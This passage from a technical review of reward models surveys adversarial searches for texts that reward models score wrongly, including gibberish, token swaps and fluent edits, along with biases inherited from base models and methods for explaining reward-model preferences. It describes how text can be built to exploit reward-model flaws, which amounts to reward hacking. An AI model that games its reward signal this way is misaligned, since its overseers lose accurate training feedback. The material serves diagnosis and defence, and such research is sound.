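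The flaws Adv-RM finds are much easier for a developer to use than gibberish. A developer can delete the punctuation from a hundred good answers and see whether their scores rise, but a string of placeholder tokens suggests no such test. The two kinds of search also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish beat GPT-5's answers by 16 points or more on one reward model, while an Adv-RM response only has to beat the average.

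Some conclusions hold whether or not the search is limited to readable text. A high rank on a benchmark doesn't prevent a reward model from scoring bad text above good text. Pathmanathan and Huang found the same with REFORM, which searches only for fluent failures. Reward models with similar ranks also overrate different things. Those in Christian and colleagues' study scored different concepts highest, those in Bukharin and colleagues' study had different flaws, and the two Skywork models in Zhang and colleagues' study scored gibberish highly when it was made of different material for each model.

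Formatting may be another, though the evidence is weaker. Asterisks appeared in the token-swap results for GRM-Gemma2-2B, and Bukharin and colleagues saw excessive formatting in policies they trained for too long on other reward models.

Claims about which subject or value a reward model favours are less reliable. "LOVE", "Imagination" and a repeated prompt all come from searches of a single reward model, and none could be predicted from the others. In the three-text example, too, the rewards stayed fixed, and β alone determined whether the plain, flattering or unreadable answer won.

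Alazraki and colleagues found that their best preambles varied widely in fluency, so they think restricting the search to human-readable text may limit performance too much. A restricted search would miss whatever made the unreadable preambles work.

### Natural and unnatural edits with the same search

No published study appears to have fixed the reward model, varied only the constraint and compared what the winning texts say. The closest is the work of Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained a reward model on Llama 3.2 3B and tried to make rejected responses outscore the preferred ones. They used three kinds of edit:

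- simple changes, such as swapping characters or duplicating words
- token swaps that the reward model's gradients suggest
- replacements that fit the surrounding words, according to ModernBERT, a language model that fills in blanks.

The search was otherwise the same. It kept 16 versions of each response, tried 256 new candidates at every step and stopped after 512 steps. The researchers used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, with three rejected responses each.

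| Type of edit | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 93.3% | 97.9 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 93.8 |
| Replacements that fit the context | 99.3% | 48.6 |

The most natural edits succeeded most often and in about half as many steps. A constraint can therefore make a search more efficient, which a comparison of maximum scores alone might not show. This may be specific to reward models, because when Tamber and colleagues attacked models that rank search results, gradient-guided swaps needed fewer steps than natural replacements.

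However, the study counts every change in ranking as a success. A replacement that fits the context might correct a mistake in the rejected response and deserve the higher score. Random misspellings are much less likely to improve the response.

The two kinds of edits exploited partly different weaknesses. After the reward model was trained against gradient-guided swaps, which produce strange text, those swaps took an average of 258 steps instead of 93.8. Natural replacements still succeeded 97.0% of the time and took only 76.2 steps, so the training left many of the errors on more natural text in place.

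Inserting an unrelated but fluent sentence into a good response raised its score only 2.33% of the time, so fluency alone was evidently not enough to raise it.

### A controlled comparison

Tamber and colleagues started from existing responses and stopped as soon as one overtook its rival, so their results don't show which texts each kind of edit would eventually favour. An experiment that did could work as follows:

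1. Choose three public reward models built on different language models, and 50 prompts that people can answer in about 12 tokens.
2. Use one token-swap search throughout, with the same starting texts, length limit and number of reward scores in every condition.
3. Run it without a constraint, then with a loose and a strict upper limit on cross-entropy. Set the limits from real answers to the same prompts. A limit keeps fluency comparable between prompts, which a fixed λ does not.
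4. Repeat the constrained runs with a second reference model from another family. This gives five conditions in all.
5. Run each condition from five different starting texts, because Christian and colleagues' results show how much the start can matter.
6. Have people who don't know the condition record the properties of each winning text, such as its subject, formatting, hedging and praise for the reader.

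This makes 3,750 runs. They would take about nine days on one graphics card if each took about 200 seconds, the time Thompson and colleagues report for 12-token texts.

The analysis would compare pairs of winning texts for the same prompt and measure how many recorded properties they share. Suppose, as an invented example, that the texts share 80% of their properties when only the starting text differs, 60% when the constraint also differs, and 75% when the starting text and the reward model differ but the constraint is the same. Changing the constraint would then reduce the share of common properties by 20 percentage points, and changing the reward model would reduce it by only 5, so the constraint would affect what the texts appear to show more than the reward model would.

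KL regularization and best-of-n sampling don't fit into a token-swap search. Researchers could instead pool all the texts from these runs, add several thousand samples from each reference model, and score every text with the reward models and the reference models. They could then calculate which texts each method would favour at different values of β and n. Since every method would choose from the same pool, a failed search could not explain differences between their choices.

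One-token answers would make a good pilot because the pool can include every possible answer. Christian and colleagues have already scored the full vocabularies, so the main work left is to compute each token's probability as a complete answer under several reference models.

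## How can the reward model's preferences be separated from the language model's?

A constrained search combines scores from a reward model and a reference model. In principle, researchers can remove the reference model's contribution, but the remaining score still reflects more than human preferences, because a reward model starts as a language model and keeps some of that model's biases after training on human comparisons.

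### Values inherited from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured these leanings in ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They used a psychology dictionary of agency words, which concern individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friendship"). Each reward model scored the words as answers to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing ever.

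For questions about the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33. For questions about the worst thing, the difference between the families reversed. A general preference for familiar words can't explain this reversal, because a familiar word should score well on both questions.

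The underlying language models showed the same pattern, even before chat training. Christian and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 of these words after the same questions. Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did on the positive questions, and the pattern again reversed on the negative ones.

One experiment tested whether the base model causes the difference by training two new reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical settings and the same 77,000 comparisons. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the difference. Even with that many, a gap remained between a Qwen-based reward model and the other two.

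These results help explain why, of two reward models from the same developer, GRM-Gemma2-2B gave its highest one-token score to "LOVE" and GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave its highest to "freedom". Both had learned from more than 630,000 comparisons. But their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, so it may also preserve more of the base model's values than usual.

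In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for a related effect in 4,800 full responses to real user prompts, rather than in single words. For each of ten language models, they calculated how much more probable a response was under that model than the median for the other nine, and divided the result by the response's length in bytes. This subtracts general fluency and leaves what is distinctive about that model's style.

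They then compared the result with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Squaring these larger values suggests that one language model's style accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in reward ranks. But a capable language model may also give higher probabilities to better answers, so the correlations don't prove that the reward models respond to style itself.

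Removing such a preference from inside the reward model appears difficult. Fein and colleagues reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty by finding a single direction in the reward model's internal state that tracked each bias, then subtracting that direction. They class sensitivity to a language model's style among the biases that are hard to remove this way, because it is too entangled with the content of the response.

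### One bias can count twice

If the reference model comes from the same family as the reward model, the search may apply the same bias twice, once through the reward and once through the fluency constraint. This can easily happen by accident. Llama 3 models were the base for half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025). Gradient-guided searches such as EPO also require the two models to share a tokenizer, which favours a reference model from the same family.

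A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a reward is the sum of a human preference h(y) and a small leaning towards text that the base model finds probable:

r(y) = h(y) + a · log p(y).

If p is also the reference model, the optimal policy under a KL penalty becomes

π*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + a/β) · exp(h(y) / β).

In the exponent 1 + a/β, the 1 comes from the reference model and the a/β from the reward model. With a = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 3. If people like "freedom" and "love" equally but the base model gives "freedom" four times the probability, the optimal policy produces "freedom" 4³ = 64 times as often. A reference model that gave the two words equal probability would lower this to 4² = 16. The inherited gap in reward is only 0.14 points, which alone would predict that people choose "freedom" 53% of the time.

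Real reward models won't follow this equation exactly, and the inherited leaning may be larger for some subjects than for others. But the example shows why a weak KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. Lowering β reduces the relative influence of the reference model, but it also amplifies everything in the reward, including any inherited leaning.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows how the reference model biases the optimal policy. At β = 1, the policy matches the reward model's predicted preference between two responses only if the reference model assigns them equal probability. Replacing KL with another divergence from the same general family does not remove this bias. Christian and colleagues add that better regularization would address only half of the problem, because the reward is also biased.

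### Dividing out the reference model

The formula for the KL optimum also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / p(y)) + β · log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. Anyone who knows β and can compute both models' probabilities can recover every difference in reward from the policy, without access to the reward model.

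In the three-text example used earlier, the reference model gave the plain answer a probability of 0.99 and the flattering one 0.01. At β = 1, the optimal policy gave them 93.1% and 6.9%. Dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model and taking logarithms gives −0.06 and 1.93, so the flattering answer's reward is 1.99 points higher. At β = 0.2, where the policy gave them 0.4% and 99.6%, the same calculation, with the difference multiplied by β, gives 2.02 points. The true difference is 2, and the errors come from rounding the percentages. Dividing by the reference model's probabilities therefore recovers the same reward difference from both policies, even though they usually give different answers.

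In the "freedom" example, this division lowers the ratio from 64 to 16. The remaining factor of 16 comes from the reward model, so the division can't remove it. To separate the base model's influence on that factor, researchers need to change the base model while keeping the human comparisons fixed, as Christian and colleagues did in their controlled training. Preferences shared by reward models from several families are more likely to reflect human preferences than those of any one model, but the families may still share biases if they learned from much of the same text.

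The reverse calculation is exact only if training reached the optimum. Otherwise it returns the rewards for which the policy would have been optimal, and these can be badly wrong. Suppose training at β = 0.1 settles on the flattering answer and never finds the gibberish, whose probability stays at the original 10^−30. The ratio is then 1 for the gibberish and about 100 for the flattering answer. The calculation puts the flattering answer 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46 points above the gibberish, although the flattering answer's true reward is 7 points lower.

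A language model can compute a probability for any string, but for strings never sampled in training, the probability is a side effect of what the model learned from other text. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview of preference training, warns that rewards recovered in this way are undefined where the reference probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is small. An unconstrained search mostly finds text whose reference probability is zero or small.

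Christian and colleagues calculated the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B as log q − log p for every token, where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. The raw differences were largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. For example, a token whose probability rises from 10^−14 to 10^−9 has a difference of 11.5 nats, while one that rises from 10% to 50% has a difference of only 1.6.

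Their solution was to weight each difference by the token's average probability under the two models:

½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p).

The junk token then scores about 6 × 10^−9 and the ordinary one 0.48. With this measure, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished Llama, while a Markdown formatting mark and "Love" most distinguished Gemma. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models tested.

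They also tested the measure on a case with a known answer, a version of Gemma they had trained to reply with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". Those ten words were the weighted measure's top ten tokens. This is good evidence that it finds changes in a model's visible output. But the weighting makes the result depend on probability again, so the measure no longer recovers the reward. A response with a very high reward that both models almost never produce would again score near zero.

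### Checks on the result of a search

A researcher who has the reward model can score any text directly. It is harder to tell which properties of the text a search selects are there because of the reward. The table lists six ways to check this.

| Check | What it would reveal | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Report reward and log-probability separately | Whether a text won on reward or on predictability | Used |
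| Repeat the search with a constant or shuffled reward | What the search returns without the reward model's preferences | Proposal |
| Vary λ or β | Which properties remain as the constraint weakens | Used for other targets and to track scores, but apparently not to compare what a reward model's winning texts say |
| Change the reference model | Which properties depend on one language model's idea of natural text | Used for correlations, but only a proposal for repeated searches |
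| Minimize as well as maximize | Which properties appear at both extremes | Used without a fluency penalty |
| Edit one attribute and rescore | Whether that attribute changes the score | Used |

Reporting the reward model's score and the language model's score separately takes almost no extra work. If a penalized search of GRM-Gemma2-2B returned "Love" instead of "LOVE", which the reward model scores higher, the separate scores would show that the capitalization came from the penalty.

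The simplest control is to repeat the search with a constant in place of the reward model's score. A perplexity-penalized search then returns the most predictable text it can find, a KL-regularized policy stays at the reference model, and best-of-n returns a random sample. If a feature of the original results also appears in these, the reward model isn't needed to explain it.

Shuffling reassigns the reward values among the texts at random. For best-of-n, this again amounts to choosing a sample at random, so the researcher can simply compare how often a feature appears in the winners and in all the samples. Suppose 40% of all samples mention love. If 45% of the winners mention it, the reward model contributed little to that preference, and if 90% do, it contributed a lot. Token-swap searches are harder to shuffle because they keep creating new texts. A program could give each new text a fixed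 random score from a similar range, but these scores have no useful gradients, so both the real and shuffled searches would have to run without gradients.

Changing λ or β requires a similar count. If bold formatting appears in most winning texts at every penalty strength, including zero, the penalty alone can't explain it. If it appears only under a strong penalty, the reference model is the more likely source. Changing the reference model tests this more directly, especially if the replacement comes from a different family than the reward model, but the tokenizer rule makes such a replacement harder in gradient-guided searches.

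Searching for the lowest-scoring text as well as the highest helps because a fluency constraint favours predictable text in both searches. With a perplexity penalty, the researcher would maximize r(y) − λ · H(y) and then −r(y) − λ · H(y). If both searches return a polite opening sentence, that sentence probably comes from the constraint or the prompt. The questions about the best and worst things are a similar check, but they reverse the prompt instead of the reward.

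None of these checks can remove a bias that the reward model inherited from its base model. A reward model built on Llama might score "freedom" highly under every constraint and with every reference model. The checks would then correctly show that the preference is the reward model's, but not whether it came from people or from Llama.

### Editing one attribute at a time

A maximal-reward text differs from an ordinary response in many ways, so researchers can use it to form explanations for its high score but not to test them. They can test an explanation by changing one attribute of an ordinary response and checking whether the score changes. Some edits need no language model. For example, Fein and colleagues put the same hedging phrase ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think") before answers without changing the answers' content. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the reward models'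 accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Most attributes are harder to change with a template. A researcher might instead ask a language model to make a response more positive and change nothing else, but the model may make other changes too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o almost always corrected typos, whatever it was asked to change. To show how this can distort the result, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel.

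One review that began with a vowel and contained typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and this version scored −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the two-point gain did not come from changing the first letter.

RATE therefore compares the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original. If y has the attribute, the estimated effect is

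r(y rewritten twice) − r(y rewritten once),

where the first rewrite removes the attribute and the second restores it. Both texts have had their typos corrected, so the corrections cancel out. In the experiment with vowels, this estimate stayed near zero as the number of typos grew, while a single rewrite and a simple comparison of averages both showed a false effect. On real reward models, simple comparisons also gave much larger effects for length than RATE did, so some reports of length bias may reflect differences between the responses compared.

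Reber and colleagues prove that RATE works if two conditions hold. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the change, and their effect on the reward must add to the attribute's effect. The second condition limits how well RATE separates the reward model's preferences from the language model's. RATE measures how the reward model responds to an attribute in GPT-4o's prose, and the reward model could respond differently to the same attribute in clumsy or informal text.

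### RewardExplainer: learning which explanations survive an edit

RATE needs a person to choose the attribute in advance. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to suggest the attributes instead. The method works on two ordinary responses to the same prompt, one of which the reward model scores higher:

1. The explainer names behaviours that might account for the difference, such as answering the question before adding context.
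2. A second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both edited responses. The explanation passes if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.
4. Training makes the explainer more likely to give explanations that pass and less likely to give ones that fail.

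On responses not used in training, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. Yet a language model could usually tell from an explanation which response the reward model had scored higher, and it was right 82% to 92% of the time with the trained explainers. An explanation can therefore describe the difference between two responses correctly without naming what changed the score.

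Passing both tests doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right either. In one published example, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the lower-scoring response confusingly suggests that cattle have wings. To make it more direct, the rewriter added a first sentence saying that cattle cannot fly, and the score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. But the new sentence also corrected the answer, which may account for much of the gain. Making the higher-scoring response less direct is a cleaner test, because the edited version still said that cattle can't fly, but only at the end of a sentence about anatomy. Its score fell from 7.062 to 5.750.

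Language models can influence RewardExplainer at several points. The explainer first learned from explanations that GPT-4o wrote, so it probably starts with the kinds of behaviour that GPT-4o tends to identify. The explainer is also given only ordinary responses, so it is unlikely to suggest that a reward model gives high scores to strings of placeholder tokens. The rewriter may then make unrequested changes that improve or damage the text.

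Requiring both tests to pass gives some protection. A rewriter that improves every text would pass the first test but fail the second, and one that makes every text worse would fail the first and pass the second. He and colleagues also had two models rate how well the edits changed only the intended behaviour, and the average ratings were above 9 out of 10. However, one of these models had written the edits, and the other came from the same company. Human ratings, a rewriter from another model family, or RATE's second rewrite would be a stronger check.

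He and colleagues used the explanations to identify six superficial behaviours that one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, seemed to favour, including padding and overly decisive wording. They added these behaviours to rejected responses and retrained the model to keep scoring the altered responses below the preferred ones. Its accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra training itself, and the explanations added about 2.5 percentage points.

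### Fitting a written rubric

OpenAI researchers have tried to summarize a reward model's preferences in a document that people can read. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method called ARGO, which searches for a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. A fixed language model reads the rubric and judges pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write rubrics that bring the judge's preferences closer to the reward model's. For each pair, the objective is to minimize

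KL(the reward model's preference probabilities ‖ the judge's, given the rubric).

They applied this to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first put concrete results ahead of accuracy and tolerated "minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and using a confident tone. The rubric for the second favoured direct, accurate answers and penalized invented details. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so differences between the people don't explain all of the contrast.

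Judges using the first group's rubrics agreed with that group's reward model on about 76% of new pairs. Rubrics trained on the people's original choices instead were only about 64% accurate. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out inconsistent human judgements, which makes its preferences easier to describe.

A language model's preferences probably enter ARGO mainly through the judge. The judge already prefers some responses to others, so the rubric only has to correct it where it disagrees with the reward model. If both prefer tidy formatting, a successful rubric need not mention formatting. Conversely, a criterion may appear because it happens to push this particular judge towards the right answers. The most accurate rubrics for the experts' reward model came late in training, after most explicit weights and overrides had disappeared. This could mean that simpler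 rubrics generalize better, as Sodhi and colleagues conclude, but they also leave more of each decision to the judge, including how to combine the criteria.

One proposed test is to give the judge an empty rubric and measure how often it agrees with the reward model. If it agreed 70% of the time, a rubric that raised the figure to 76% would explain much less of the agreement than 76% suggests. A second proposal is to give the finished rubric to a judge from another model family, or to people. If agreement stayed high, the criteria would be more likely to describe the reward model than to exploit one judge's habits.

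RewardExplainer and ARGO have an advantage over maximal-reward text because their explanations have to account for the scores of ordinary responses that the search did not choose. This also limits what they can find, since a rubric could agree with a reward model on every ordinary pair of responses without revealing the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found.

### Matching the constraint to the purpose

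A search meant to predict what a trained policy will write should keep the language model's influence, using the same starting language model and the same β as the training run. If the reward model and the starting model share a bias, both will push the policy toward it, so the prediction should include both effects.

Best-of-n results are a poor guide to how a reward model will perform in reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models by using each to choose the best of 16 responses from Tülu 3 8B. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. The study then trained Tülu 3 8B by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Most reasonably good reward models led to similar results, but performance dropped significantly when the reward model started from a different model than the policy did. This happened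 even with reward models based on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares its pretrained base with Tülu 3 8B. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap.

The experiment measured how well the policies performed on tests, not what kind of text they wrote. But if the pairing of the two models matters this much for quality, it may well affect style and content too. In that case, the results of a search that uses a reference model chosen for convenience could fail to apply to any policy that is actually being trained.

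When searching for failures, the source of a text matters less than whether the reward model scores it wrongly. One bad response with a high score is enough to show a failure, and a researcher can confirm it directly. The best approach is therefore to search under several constraints that reach different kinds of text, and also with no constraint. Reference models from other families help because a relative of the reward model may rarely write the text that the reward model misjudges. The developer can afterwards use the policy's own probabilities to check whether a failure is likely to appear during training.

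Explaining a reward model's preferences to people requires the most separation. Using a reference model from another family avoids counting an inherited bias twice, and with an upper limit on cross-entropy, the search stops rewarding predictability once the text is readable. Researchers can then look for properties that recur across constraints and starting texts, and test each one by editing ordinary responses. If the explanation is meant to describe human values, they also need to compare reward models built on different base models. Otherwise, an accurate account of the reward model's preferences may partly describe what Llama or Gemma learned before training on human preferences.
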